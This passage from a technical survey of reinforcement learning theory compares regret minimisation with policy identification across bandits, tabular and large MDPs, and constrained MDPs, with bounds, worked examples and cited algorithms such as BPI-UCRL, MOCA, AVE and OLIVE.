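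Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 arms are within ε of the best. A random sample of 30 arms has about a 96% chance of including at least one of these good arms, so the learner can find one without trying most of the others. To certify that the arm is good, it must try all 10,000 at least once, because any untried arm might be far better. In general, if m of n arms are good, finding one takes a number of pulls proportional to n/m, while certifying that it is good takes at least n pulls.

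Katz-Samuels and Jamieson tested this on ratings from a *New Yorker* caption contest with 9,061 captions, which readers had marked as funny or not. LUCB, a standard identification method, needed several million simulated ratings to certify that a caption was within about 0.32 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own method, which does not certify its choice, settled on captions within ε of the best several orders of magnitude sooner than LUCB did, for a wide range of ε. They argue that designers should aim for methods that find a good option quickly, even if the learner cannot verify that it is good, because such methods can benefit when good options are common. Zhao and colleagues point out that methods for a fixed number of trials, such as Sequential Halving, are already of this kind.

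That argument is persuasive when the budget is fixed, because the user will take the recommendation at the end with or without a certificate. It is weaker when the user has to decide whether further exploration is worthwhile.

Certifying a policy also takes far fewer episodes against a fixed standard than against an unknown optimum. A user who only needs a policy whose value exceeds a stated amount can test it in fresh episodes. In the tree MDP with 20 steps, about 48,000 test episodes measure a policy's value to within 0.05 with 90% confidence, however many states there are. The test cannot show whether a better policy exists. The second repair of the regret-to-PAC conversion, which tests several candidates and keeps the best, has the same limitation, so its guarantee of near-optimality still comes from the worst-case regret bound.

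### Optimism with its own stopping rule

None of this rules out optimistic exploration. An optimistic learner can identify a policy if its stopping rule uses the data instead of a regret bound, as in BPI-UCRL. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* gives the first instance-dependent analysis of this algorithm. After each episode, the learner computes an upper and a lower bound on every Q-value, working backwards from the last step:

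Q̄ₕ(s, a) = min{H − h + 1, r̂ₕ(s, a) + bₕ(s, a) + Σ P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) V̄ₕ₊₁(s′)},

Q̲ₕ(s, a) = max{0, r̂ₕ(s, a) − bₕ(s, a) + Σ P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) V̲ₕ₊₁(s′)}.

Here r̂ and P̂ are the observed average rewards and transition frequencies, and V̄ and V̲ are the highest values of Q̄ and Q̲ in each state. The bonus b is (H − h + 1)√(β/n), capped at H − h + 1, where n is the number of visits and β grows with log(1/δ) and with S log n.

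The learner explores by following the upper bounds, which is essentially UCBVI with its simpler bonus. It stops when V̄ and V̲ differ by at most ε at the start of the episode, and recommends the policy that is greedy for the lower bounds. On the tree MDP, this stopping rule keeps the learner from stopping too early. An untried leaf action has a high upper bound, which keeps V̄ high at the root, so the learner keeps going to such actions until it has tested them. This exploration adds no regret because all the paths are equally good.

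### Conditional return gaps

How long BPI-UCRL takes depends on how badly a policy must do, somewhere along its way, if it uses a given action. For action a in state s at step h, the conditional return gap is

Δ̃ₕ(s, a) = min over π, max over (ℓ, s′), of [V⋆ₗ(s′) − V^π_ℓ(s′)],

where V^π_ℓ(s′) is what policy π earns from state s′ at step ℓ onwards. The minimum is over deterministic policies that have some chance of taking a in s at step h, and the maximum is over all the steps and states that π has some chance of reaching.

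In the opening two-step example, the wrong action in s₂ has an ordinary gap of 0.2. A policy that starts with a and errs only in s₂ loses 0.02 measured from the start of the episode, because it reaches s₂ one time in ten. Measured from s₂, it loses 0.2, so the conditional return gap is also 0.2. If action a instead always leads to s₁, the best value is 0.8, and any policy that visits s₂ has to start with b. Such a policy loses at least 0.3, or 0.5 if it also takes the wrong action in s₂, so that action's conditional return gap rises to 0.5 while its ordinary gap stays at 0.2. The conditional return gap is always at least as large as both the ordinary gap and the loss measured from the start of the episode.

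With probability at least 1 − δ, BPI-UCRL returns an ε-optimal policy within about

H⁴ log(1/δ) × Σ 1/(p_min(s, a) × max{Δ̃ₕ(s, a), ε}²)

episodes, leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that grows with S. The sum is over all reachable combinations of step, state and action. The quantity p_min is the lowest positive probability with which any deterministic policy visits the combination.

The proof is unusually short. It counts how often the learner chooses a policy that could visit a combination, rather than how often the learner visits it.

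1. Among all the combinations that an episode's policy could visit, call the one with the largest bonus the target. Every episode has a target, so the learner can bound the length of the run by bounding how often each combination is the target.
2. Because the learner is optimistic, its loss from any state that it could reach is at most twice the expected sum of the remaining bonuses. There are at most H of these, and none is larger than the target's bonus b, so the loss is at most 2Hb.
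3. A combination that has been the target Z times has received at least about p_min × Z visits, so b is at most about H√(β/(p_min Z)).
4. By definition, the policy loses at least Δ̃ from some state that it could reach. Therefore Δ̃ ≤ 2H²√(β/(p_min Z)), which gives Z ≤ 4H⁴β/(p_min Δ̃²).

The part with ε comes from the stopping rule. Until the learner stops, ε is at most 3Hb, and the same steps give Z ≤ 9H⁴β/(p_min ε²). The full proof has larger constants because it must sum the bonuses over the run.

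The bound's constants are enormous. With 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a single combination that has a gap of 1 and that every relevant policy is certain to visit adds about 300 million episodes. The bound also has two other weaknesses. First, an action that an optimal policy uses has a conditional return gap of zero, so it always contributes at least 1/ε² to the sum, however much better the best policy is than the rest. Second, p_min can be tiny. BPI-UCRL also has a worst-case bound of order H⁴SA/ε², so the instance-dependent bound is no improvement if an optimal policy uses even one combination with p_min below 1/(SA).

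### Neither bound is always smaller

MOCA's bound depends on the highest probability of visiting a combination, whereas BPI-UCRL's depends on the lowest. In Wagenmaker and colleagues' first example, the highest probability of visiting the rare state s₂ is 1 and the lowest is 0.01. If the gap there is 0.1, the wrong action adds 1/(0.01 × 0.1²) = 10,000 to BPI-UCRL's sum and 1/0.1² = 100 to MOCA's. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that an optimistic sampling rule cannot, in general, avoid the dependence on p_min, because an optimistic learner will often take the most rewarding way to a state even when it is the least likely to get there.

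BPI-UCRL's bound can be smaller when an MDP has many near-ties between actions in states that no good policy visits. Suppose the first step offers one good action and 100 poor ones, and each poor action loses 0.5 and leads to its own state. Two actions differ by 0.01 in each of the 100 poor states and by 0.5 in the good state. All transitions are deterministic. The leading terms, without constants, logarithms or the factor log(1/δ), are as follows.

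| Required accuracy ε | BPI-UCRL | MOCA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 340,000 | 40 million |
| 0.001 | 32 million | 8 million |

At ε = 0.01, MOCA's bound includes the samples needed to separate 100 pairs of nearly equal actions, although a few visits are enough to show that none of these actions can belong to a good policy. At ε = 0.001 the order reverses, because MOCA can stop as soon as it has eliminated all but one action in every state, whereas BPI-UCRL has to narrow its estimate of the best value to within 0.001. No one has yet combined the larger gaps of one bound with the higher visit probabilities of the other. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* leaves open which elimination rule would let MOCA's exploration use those gaps.

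### When transitions are deterministic

The main objection to optimism does not apply if each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. A deterministic policy then visits a combination either in every episode or never, so p_min is 1 for every reachable combination. The best policy cannot reach a state only once in a hundred episodes, so the learner has no reason to take a poor action to get there more often.

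The conditional return gap also becomes simpler. A deterministic policy's loss from any point on its path is the sum of the gaps it has yet to incur, and this sum is largest at the start. The conditional return gap therefore equals the return gap in the analysis of EPRL. If BPI-UCRL knows that the transitions are deterministic, it can use smaller bonuses, and its bound becomes

H² log(1/δ) × Σ 1/max{Δ̃ₕ(s, a), ε}².

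This is within a factor of order H³ of the lower bound for deterministic MDPs. Two of the three factors of H are visible in the formula. The third arises because the sum counts visits instead of episodes. Removing it requires deliberate coverage of the kind EPRL uses.

The claim of near-optimality needs a qualification when there is a single best path and ε is smaller than the gap to the next best. The lower bound then stops growing as ε shrinks, but BPI-UCRL's bound still grows as 1/ε². With a gap of 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the relevant term is 100 in the lower bound and 1 million in BPI-UCRL's. Tirinzoni and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated BPI-UCRL and EPRL on ten random deterministic MDPs with 2 states, 2 actions and 3 steps, for values of ε between 0.05 and 10 times the smallest gap. At large ε, BPI-UCRL needed fewer episodes, though EPRL never needed more than three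 times as many. At small ε, EPRL needed fewer by several orders of magnitude, because it could eliminate every alternative long before its estimates were accurate to within ε. This suggests that the problem is the stopping rule, which an optimistic learner could in principle replace with a better one.

### What this changes in the dispute

Theorem 4 answers a question that Wagenmaker and colleagues left open. MOCA's guarantee includes a term proportional to the number of near-ties divided by ε², and they asked whether a better method could avoid it. Converting a gap-dependent regret bound suggests a sample complexity without this term, of order Σ 1/(Δε) times a power of 1/δ, where the sum is only over actions with a positive gap. In the tree MDP, only one action has a positive gap, so the conversion suggests about 1/ε² episodes, whatever the size of the tree. But every method needs at least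 order SA/ε² episodes there, so that figure is unattainable. Near-ties therefore require some extra episodes on such problems, though not in the earlier contextual bandit with two states.

The theorem shows that an instance-dependent regret bound cannot replace an analysis of the stopping time. It is not evidence that low-regret learners explore badly, because its lower bound applies equally to MOCA and every other identification method. It also does not weaken the worst-case conversion, which allows for order H³SA/ε² episodes, more than the tree requires. The separate argument that low-regret exploration is slow to reach rare states depends on the examples with random transitions.

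How many episodes a given MDP with random transitions really requires was still unclear in 2022, as no lower bound covered the general case. Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann (2023), in *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one. They proved that, as δ goes to zero, the number of episodes divided by log(1/δ) is at least

2 × min over π̂ and ρ, max over π, of Σ (wₕ(s, a; π) − wₕ(s, a; π̂))²/(wₕ(s, a; ρ) × (Δ(π) − Δ(π̂) + ε)²),

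where Δ(π) is a policy's shortfall from the best. The learner picks the ε-optimal policy π̂ that is easiest to certify and the best exploration policy ρ, and then has to rule out the most troublesome rival π. The rival is hard to rule out if it visits different places from π̂ and earns nearly as much. On the tree MDP, this gives at least about SA/(2ε²), eight times the figure in Theorem 4.

PEDEL comes within a factor of order H⁵ of this bound, plus a term of order H⁶/ε² when the best policies are tied, but it has to list every policy. Al-Marjani and colleagues ask whether any algorithm with a practical running time can do as well. Some bandit algorithms can, so a negative answer would show a real difference between the two settings. *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still described the best results for tabular episodic MDPs as only near-optimal. PIPS, the method of Kone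 and Jamieson, has since matched the lower bound for exact identification as δ goes to zero, but its proof assumes a unique optimal policy. This assumption excludes MDPs like the tree, where ties make certification difficult.

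## Whether the two goals still agree in large problems

The worst-case results so far mostly apply to problems small enough for a table with an entry for every state and action. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ states, so no program could fill in such a table. In large problems, the learner instead starts with a class of candidate models or value functions and assumes one of them is correct. It can then use what it observes after one action to learn about many others.

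The regret-to-PAC conversion still works, because it uses only the average loss of the policies played. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023), on problems where the learner cannot see the state directly, notes that keeping regret low is therefore at least as hard as identification. It can be much harder if the most informative actions earn low rewards.

### A costly test

Suppose a factory can make a part with any of A machine settings. Each setting produces a working part with its own probability, which is at least one half. The factory receives a reward of 1 for each working part but never observes these rewards. On any day, it can run a test instead of making parts. The test earns no reward and gives one pass-or-fail result for every setting.

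If the factory only wants to identify a good setting, it should test every day. By Hoeffding's inequality, it can recommend an ε-optimal setting with probability 1 − δ after

2 ln(2A/δ)/ε²

tests. With 1,000 settings, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2,100 tests. With a million settings, it is only about 3,500, because the number grows with the logarithm of A.

If lost production counts, the factory has to limit its testing. Suppose it runs m tests and then uses the best-looking setting for the rest of n days. Each test loses at most 1, and each later day loses at most √(2L/m), where L = ln(2A/δ). Its regret is therefore at most

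m + n√(2L/m).

The best choice is m = (n²L/2)^(1/3), which gives a regret of 3m. With 1,000 settings and a million days, that means about 17,400 tests and a regret of up to 52,300.

No learner can guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than n^(2/3). Suppose one setting works with probability 0.75, and another works with probability either 0.75 + Δ or 0.75 − Δ, where Δ is small. Finding out which is better takes about 1/Δ² tests, and each test loses at least 0.75. A learner that runs far fewer tests will often use the wrong setting in one of the two cases, and so loses on the order of Δn. When Δ = n^(−1/3), both losses are of order n^(2/3).

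The average regret falls to ε only after about 13.5L/ε³ days, so the conversion takes much longer than testing every day.

| Required accuracy ε | Testing every day | Converting the low-regret learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,100 | 143,000 |
| 0.01 | 212,000 | 143 million |
| 0.001 | 21 million | 143 billion |

A low-regret learner given n in advance can do all its testing first, and a user could stop it then and take its recommendation. But if its regret must stay of order t^(2/3) on every day t, it can run only about t^(2/3) tests by day t. It therefore needs on the order of 1/ε³ days to collect enough data, however well someone analyses the data.

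When identification takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds, the difference in powers of ε cannot be larger than this, because explore then commit always achieves regret of order n^(2/3).

### When the rewards are visible

When there are many actions, the two goals can conflict even if rewards are visible. If the factory could see whether each part worked, it could ignore the test and run an ordinary bandit algorithm, with regret of order √(An). The best worst-case regret would then be the smaller of n^(2/3) and √(An), up to constants and logarithms. √(An) is smaller only when n exceeds about A³, which is a billion days for 1,000 settings.

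The conversion therefore takes about 1/ε or A/ln A times as long as direct testing, whichever is smaller. That is at most about 3 times as long with four settings, and about 100 times as long with a million settings and ε = 0.01. For very small ε, both methods need a number of days proportional to 1/ε², but the conversion still needs about A/ln A times as many.

Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning*, prove that a related conflict exists for bandits with visible rewards and noise of variance 1. For every d, they construct a class of bandits in which finding the best arm with probability 3/4 takes between d and 80d rounds. Any learner that does so within n rounds has expected regret at least d/128 on some bandit in the class. A different algorithm has regret at most 8√(2n log n) on the same class, for every n.

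A simplified version of their construction has two good arms, with averages of 1 and 1 − 1/d. A poor arm has an average of 0.5 + 1/√d or 0.5 − 1/√d, depending on which good arm is better. Pulling the poor arm shows which good arm is better in about d rounds, whereas comparing the good arms directly takes about d². A low-regret learner gains little from finding out, because using the wrong good arm loses only 1/d per round.

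The conflict disappears here if the user accepts an error of 1/d, since either good arm is then acceptable. The constants also matter, because with n = 80d the lower bound of d/128 exceeds the other algorithm's regret bound only when d is above about 4.5 billion.

Brukhim and colleagues also show that no measure of a class's size like those used in classification theory can determine how many rounds identification takes. Given any class, they change the reward of one arm so that it encodes which arm was best before the change. If rewards are observed without noise, identification then takes at most two pulls, however complex the rest of the class is.

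### The decision-estimation coefficient

The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) measures how much reward a learner must give up to get information about a class of models. Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin introduced it in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021). The DEC is the value of a game in which the learner chooses a probability distribution over policies, and an adversary then chooses the true model M from the class. The learner loses reward if its policies perform poorly in M, but the adversary is penalised if those policies would reveal how M differs from a reference model M̄, such as the learner's current estimate.

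Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, replace the penalty with a hard limit. Write loss(π, M) for the shortfall of policy π from the best policy in M. Let D²(π, M) be the squared Hellinger distance between what the learner would observe under π in M and in M̄. This distance is zero if π cannot tell the two models apart. The version for regret is

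r-dec(η) = min over p, max over M, of the average loss(π, M) under p, subject to the average D²(π, M) under p being at most η².

The version for identification is

p-dec(η) = min over p and q, max over M, of the average loss(π, M) under p, subject to the average D²(π, M) under q being at most η².

These formulas differ only in the second distribution, q. A learner that only has to identify a good policy can explore with q and recommend a policy from p. A low-regret learner must use the same distribution for both, so r-dec is never smaller than p-dec. Both coefficients use the worst reference model M̄ among all mixtures of models in the class. In the regret version, the adversary may also choose M̄ itself as the true model.

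In the factory example with hidden rewards, let M̄ be the model in which every setting works with probability 1/2, and let M be the same except that one setting works with probability 1/2 + Δ. A test gives a squared distance of about Δ² between the two models, and using a setting gives zero.

For identification, q can test every time. The limit forces Δ to be at most about η, so p-dec is of order η. For regret, suppose that p tests with probability x. The limit is now xΔ² ≤ η², so Δ can be as large as η/√x, and the average loss is about

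x/2 + η/√x.

This is smallest at x = η^(2/3), where it equals 1.5η^(2/3). For a million days, η is about 1/√n = 0.001. The identification loss is then about 0.001, while the regret is about 0.015 per day, or 15,000 in total. These calculations ignore the number of settings, which enters through the estimation term described next.

### What the coefficient guarantees

For a finite class of |𝓜| models, Foster and colleagues prove the following bounds, apart from constants and logarithms of n.

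| Goal | Every learner's worst case is at least | Some learner achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Total regret over n rounds | n × r-dec(√(1/n)) | n × r-dec(√(log\|𝓜\|/n)) |
| Expected loss of the recommendation | p-dec(√(1/n)) | p-dec(√(log\|𝓜\|/n)) |

The lower bounds require the coefficient to be at least a constant times η. The upper bound on regret requires that the coefficient not shrink too quickly with η, and it has an extra term of order √(n log|𝓜|). The proofs of the lower bounds assume that rewards are visible, so they cover the factory with visible rewards but not the one with hidden rewards. The coefficients still give the right powers of n when rewards are hidden.

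The algorithm for identification works as follows.

1. In each round, it estimates the model from the data so far and solves the game with this estimate as M̄.
2. It plays a policy drawn from q and stores p for later.
3. The estimates are accurate only on average over the run, so some of the stored distributions may be poor. The algorithm therefore picks a few rounds at random, collects fresh data with each round's q, and checks that round's estimate against them.
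4. It recommends a policy drawn from the p of the round whose estimate fits best.

Chen, Mei and Bai (2022) independently developed a penalty version of the identification coefficient in *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients*, and bounded how much larger the regret coefficient can be. A learner can play from q with a small probability α and from p otherwise. This gives it at least a fraction α of q's information and adds at most α to its loss. If p-dec(η) is of order η, choosing α to balance the information against the added loss gives r-dec(η) of order at most η^(2/3), as in the factory.

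The factor log|𝓜| appears only in the upper bounds and can be large. Chen and colleagues apply their general algorithm to tabular MDPs whose total reward per episode is at most 1. Its regret bound is of order √(S³A²H³n), compared with the best possible √(HSAn). With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, the general algorithm's bound is 100 times as large, so converting it into a guarantee for policy identification takes 10,000 times as many episodes. Foster and colleagues note that the extra log|𝓜| factor is necessary for some classes and unnecessary for others. *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (2023) notes that the coefficient usually gives the right dependence on n but can give the wrong dependence on the dimension of the problem.

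Because of this gap, the DEC is more useful for showing that the two goals differ in their powers of n than for predicting how many episodes a large problem needs. It also doesn't account for computing time. Brukhim and colleagues construct a class in which two pulls are enough to find the best arm, but the learner has to solve a hard logic puzzle between the two pulls. No algorithm can do this in polynomial time unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

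### Low Bellman rank

A gap between the two goals may come from the algorithm rather than the problem. In *√n-Regret for Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Function Approximation*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2020) closed one such gap for MDPs with low Bellman rank.

In this setting, the learner has a list of candidate Q-functions, one of which is the true Q⋆. A candidate's Bellman error under a given policy at step h is the average amount by which the candidate violates the Bellman equations in the states that the policy reaches at that step. For each step, these errors form a table with one row for each candidate's policy and one column for each candidate. The Bellman rank is the largest rank of these tables. If it is low, the errors under a few policies determine the errors under all the others, even when there are infinitely many states.

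OLIVE, an identification algorithm that Jiang and colleagues published in 2017, uses this as follows.

1. It picks the remaining candidate that predicts the highest total reward and plays its policy.
2. If the actual reward is within about ε of the prediction, it recommends that policy. The true Q⋆ is never eliminated, so the highest prediction is at least the best possible value.
3. Otherwise, it finds a step where the candidate's Bellman error is large. It collects episodes that follow the same policy up to that step and then take a random action, and it eliminates every candidate with a large error there.

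OLIVE needs on the order of 1/ε² episodes. Running it unchanged and then playing the policy it recommends gives regret of order n^(2/3). Dong and colleagues note that a better rate requires changing the algorithm.

Their version, AVE (adaptive value-function elimination), makes two changes. First, it sets the accuracy of each elimination according to the error it has just found. Suppose a policy earns x less than predicted. Since the prediction is at least the best possible value, the policy earns at most x less per episode than the best policy. Detecting errors of size x takes about 1/x² episodes, so the total loss is at most about 1/x, which is no more than √n when x is at least 1/√n.

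Second, AVE replaces the random actions because they could lose far more than x per episode. At x = 0.01, the policy loses about 100 over 10,000 episodes, but random actions could lose thousands. AVE treats the choice of action at that step as a contextual bandit, in which each candidate recommends an action for each state. It drops candidates whose recommendations earn clearly less and explores using the others. This may remove a candidate with no Bellman error, but it never removes the true Q⋆, because the actions Q⋆ recommends are optimal.

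AVE's regret is of order √n, times a factor polynomial in the Bellman rank, the numbers of actions and steps, and the logarithm of the number of candidates. The result needs further assumptions, which Dong and colleagues describe as mild. When converted to policy identification, AVE needs on the order of 1/ε² episodes, the same rate as OLIVE. The same approach would not help the factory with hidden rewards, because only the test provides information there.

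### Which classes keep the agreement

The table compares how the number of rounds or episodes depends on ε, leaving out all other factors.

| Class | Regret | Identification by conversion | Direct identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular MDPs | √n | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Linear MDPs | √n | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Low Bellman rank | √n | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Lipschitz bandits on a line | n^(2/3) | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ |
| Factory with hidden rewards | n^(2/3) | 1/ε³ | 1/ε² |

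The two goals can agree even when regret is of order n^(2/3), as Lipschitz bandits show. Each arm is a point between 0 and 1, and the average rewards of two arms differ by at most the distance between them. A peak of height ε could be in any of about 1/ε short intervals, and checking each interval takes about 1/ε² pulls. Identification therefore takes on the order of 1/ε³ pulls, which is also about how many it takes for regret of order n^(2/3) to average ε per pull.

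In linear MDPs with d features, the two goals still agree in their dependence on ε. Steier gives a bound of d³H⁴/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, for identifying an ε-optimal policy with an optimistic algorithm. The Uniform-PAC bound for FLUTE implies regret of order √n. No method can improve on the 1/ε² rate in general, because even finding the better of two noisy arms takes on the order of 1/ε² samples.

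These results do not show whether the two goals also depend on d in the same way. Foster and colleagues' lower bound on regret in linear MDPs grows as √d, while FLUTE's bound on mistakes gives a regret bound that grows as d^(3/2). The agreement also holds only in the worst case, since on some linear MDPs PEDEL can identify a policy much faster than low-regret learners can.

The goals can also agree because both are infeasible. If the learner knows only that Q⋆ is linear in d features, Foster and colleagues' lower bound on regret is exponential in d or H, whichever is smaller. Identification must then be exponentially hard too, because otherwise explore-then-commit would achieve much lower regret.

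For some broader classes, the answer depends on whether the learner can estimate each model's errors by playing that model's own best policy. When it can, Chen and colleagues prove regret of order √n. When it needs other policies, they prove that identification takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes, compared with 1/ε³ for the earlier method based on regret. These are upper bounds, so the gap between them does not show that the goals conflict. For low-rank MDPs, for example, Chen and colleagues give only identification and reward-free guarantees, but Dong and colleagues include MDPs with low-rank transitions among those with low Bellman rank, and AVE's √n regret bound covers that class under further assumptions. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, consider the worst-case theory essentially complete for problems with a single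 decision per round, but describe reinforcement learning with many steps as the current frontier.

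## How much data it takes to find a safe policy

In most of the results so far, reward is the only measure of a policy. In many applications, a policy must also keep another quantity, such as the average power consumption of a sensor network, within a limit. In the worst case, finding such a policy takes no more data than ordinary identification if the user accepts small violations of the limit, but it can take thousands of times as much if the user accepts none.

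### Constrained MDPs

In a constrained MDP, every action has a cost as well as a reward. The cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, and V_c(π) is the total cost that policy π incurs on average in an episode. The task is to

maximise V(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ b,

where b is the limit. V⋆ now means the highest value among policies that respect the limit. Theorists use two versions of the identification goal, both of which must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

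- Relaxed feasibility allows small violations: V(π̂) ≥ V⋆ − ε and V_c(π̂) ≤ b + ε.
- Strict feasibility allows none: V(π̂) ≥ V⋆ − ε and V_c(π̂) ≤ b.

The difficulty of the strict version depends on the Slater constant,

ζ = b − min over π of V_c(π),

which is the margin by which the safest policy satisfies the constraint.

Suppose a delivery robot works in episodes of 10 steps, and the cost is the number of steps it spends in a crowded corridor. It has a fast policy that earns 8 with an expected cost of 3, and a cautious one that earns 2 with an expected cost of 0.5. If the limit on expected cost is 1, then ζ is 0.5. The robot does best by using the fast policy in 20% of episodes and the cautious one in the rest, which earns 3.2 with an expected cost of exactly 1. Unlike an ordinary MDP, a constrained one may have no deterministic optimal policy.

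### Why an exact limit takes more data

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, gave an algorithm that learns from live episodes. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. The first rate is the best possible in the worst case, even without a constraint, and the second is larger by a factor of H²/ζ².

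A short calculation explains the extra factor. Suppose the learner follows the safest policy in a fraction ε/H of episodes and the optimal policy in the rest. This loses at most ε, because no policy earns more than H per episode. The optimal policy's expected cost is at most b and the safest policy's is b − ζ, so the expected cost of the mixture is at most

(1 − ε/H) × b + (ε/H) × (b − ζ) = b − εζ/H.

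The learner can therefore aim for a limit lower by εζ/H and still find a policy within ε of the best. To be sure that this policy respects the real limit, the learner must estimate expected costs to within about εζ/H. Estimating them to within x takes on the order of SAH³/x² episodes, and setting x = εζ/H gives SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²). Liu, Li and Yang's proof uses the same mixture with half the margin.

The table applies these rates to a problem with 8 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, with constants set to 1 and logarithms left out.

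| Violation allowed | Slater constant ζ | Accuracy needed for costs | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | any | 0.1 | 3.2 million |
| None | 5 | 0.05 | 12.8 million |
| None | 1 | 0.01 | 320 million |
| None | 0.1 | 0.001 | 32 billion |

In the worst case, the learner needs this much accuracy. Suppose the most rewarding policy earns 10 per episode, the safest earns nothing, and ζ and ε are both 0.1. If the rewarding policy's expected cost is exactly b, the learner must recommend using it in at least 99% of episodes. If its expected cost is b + 0.002, the learner must recommend using the safest policy in almost 2% of episodes to stay within the limit. No single recommendation is right in both cases, so the learner has to detect a difference of 0.002 in expected cost when the total cost of an episode can be as high as 10.

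Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, used this idea to prove a lower bound for discounted problems with a simulator. In these problems, 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H, where γ is the discount factor. They constructed SA + 1 constrained MDPs that differ only in how likely one action is to keep the learner in its current state. Any method that achieves strict feasibility needs on the order of SA log(1/δ)/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) simulator queries on at least one of them. Their algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

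Liu, Li and Yang argue that the same bound applies to live episodes, since a simulator can generate them. But simulating one episode takes H queries, so their argument supports a lower bound of only SAH⁴/(ε²ζ²) episodes, a factor of H below their algorithm's rate. The 2022 construction also uses the same transition probabilities at every step. Letting them differ between steps adds the missing factor of H when there is no constraint and probably does here too, but Liu, Li and Yang do not prove it.

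### When the worst case is too pessimistic

The factor H/ζ assumes that the optimal policy earns about H more than the safest one. In the robot example, it earns only 1.2 more. Lowering the robot's limit by x means moving a fraction x/0.5 of episodes from the optimal mixture to the cautious policy, which reduces the reward by 2.4x. The general formula allows for a loss of 20x.

The constraint's Lagrange multiplier, λ, is the reward lost per unit of tightening. The proof by Vaswani and colleagues first bounds the loss in terms of λ, then replaces λ with its largest possible value, which is of order H/ζ. With λ = 2.4, the robot's learner would need to estimate costs to within about ε/2.4, which takes about 6 times as much data as relaxed feasibility. The general formula gives a factor of 400. But a learner does not know λ at the start, and neither paper proves a rate that adapts to it.

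A user can also give up some reward to avoid collecting more data. If the user sets the robot's learner a limit of 0.9 and allows violations of up to 0.1, the learned policy stays within the real limit of 1, and the relaxed rate applies. The best policy at a limit of 0.9 earns 2.96, so with ε = 0.1 the guaranteed reward is 2.86 instead of the 3.1 that strict feasibility would guarantee. This works only if ζ is at least 0.1, since otherwise no policy satisfies the lower limit.

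### An algorithm for live episodes

Backward induction cannot handle the constraint directly, because the cost an action is allowed to incur depends on the costs in every other state. Liu, Li and Yang's algorithm instead uses λ as a weight on cost. For any fixed λ, maximising V(π) − λV_c(π) is an ordinary MDP problem with reward r − λc at each step, where r is the original reward and c is the cost. The learner knows the rewards and costs in advance and learns only the transitions.

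1. It estimates the transition probabilities, and updates them only when the number of visits to some combination of step, state and action has doubled.
2. It adds a bonus to each reward and subtracts one from each cost, so both estimates are optimistic.
3. It shifts the limit. For relaxed feasibility, it raises the limit by ε/2. For strict feasibility, it lowers the limit by εζ/(2H), which makes up for the underestimated costs.
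4. It finds the best policy at the current price. It then raises the price if that policy's estimated cost is above the shifted limit, and lowers the price if the cost is below it. It repeats this step many times, starting from a price of zero.
5. It plays one episode with a mixture of the policies from step 4 and records the transitions.

After K episodes, the learner recommends a mixture of all the policies it has played, as in the mixture version of the regret-to-PAC conversion. The learner's regret is of order √(SAH³K), apart from terms that depend on the shift and the number of repetitions, and its total constraint violation has a similar bound. The conversion therefore limits both the mixture's violation and its shortfall in reward. So even with a constraint, a low-regret learner can serve both regret minimisation and policy identification in the worst case.

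Raising the limit in step 3 removes ζ from the relaxed rate. Even if the safest policy only just meets the original limit, it meets the raised one with a margin of ε/2, so the Lagrange multiplier never needs to go much above 2H/ε.

Computation is a practical obstacle. For strict feasibility, step 4 needs on the order of H⁶/(ζ⁴ε²) repetitions, each of which solves an MDP. With 10 steps and ε = 0.1, that is 100 million repetitions at ζ = 1 and a trillion at ζ = 0.1. The learner can reuse the result until its model changes. The paper includes no experiments.

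The algorithm also takes ζ as an input. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate ζ to within a factor of 2 with about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) extra simulator queries, far fewer than the main task requires. A lower bound on ζ also works, though the algorithm may then collect more data than necessary. For example, a user who knows that an existing policy stays 0.5 below the limit can set ζ = 0.5.

### Large problems, several constraints and average reward

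Research from 2025 extends the simulator results in three directions. The table gives the number of queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. H is 1/(1 − γ) in the first two rows, and the paragraphs below define the other symbols.

| Setting | Violations up to ε | No violations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, d features | d²H⁴/ε² | d²H⁶/(ε²ζ²) |
| Tabular, m constraints | mSAH³/ε² | m³SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |
| Tabular, average reward | SA(B + L)/ε² | SA(B + L)/(ε²ζ²) |

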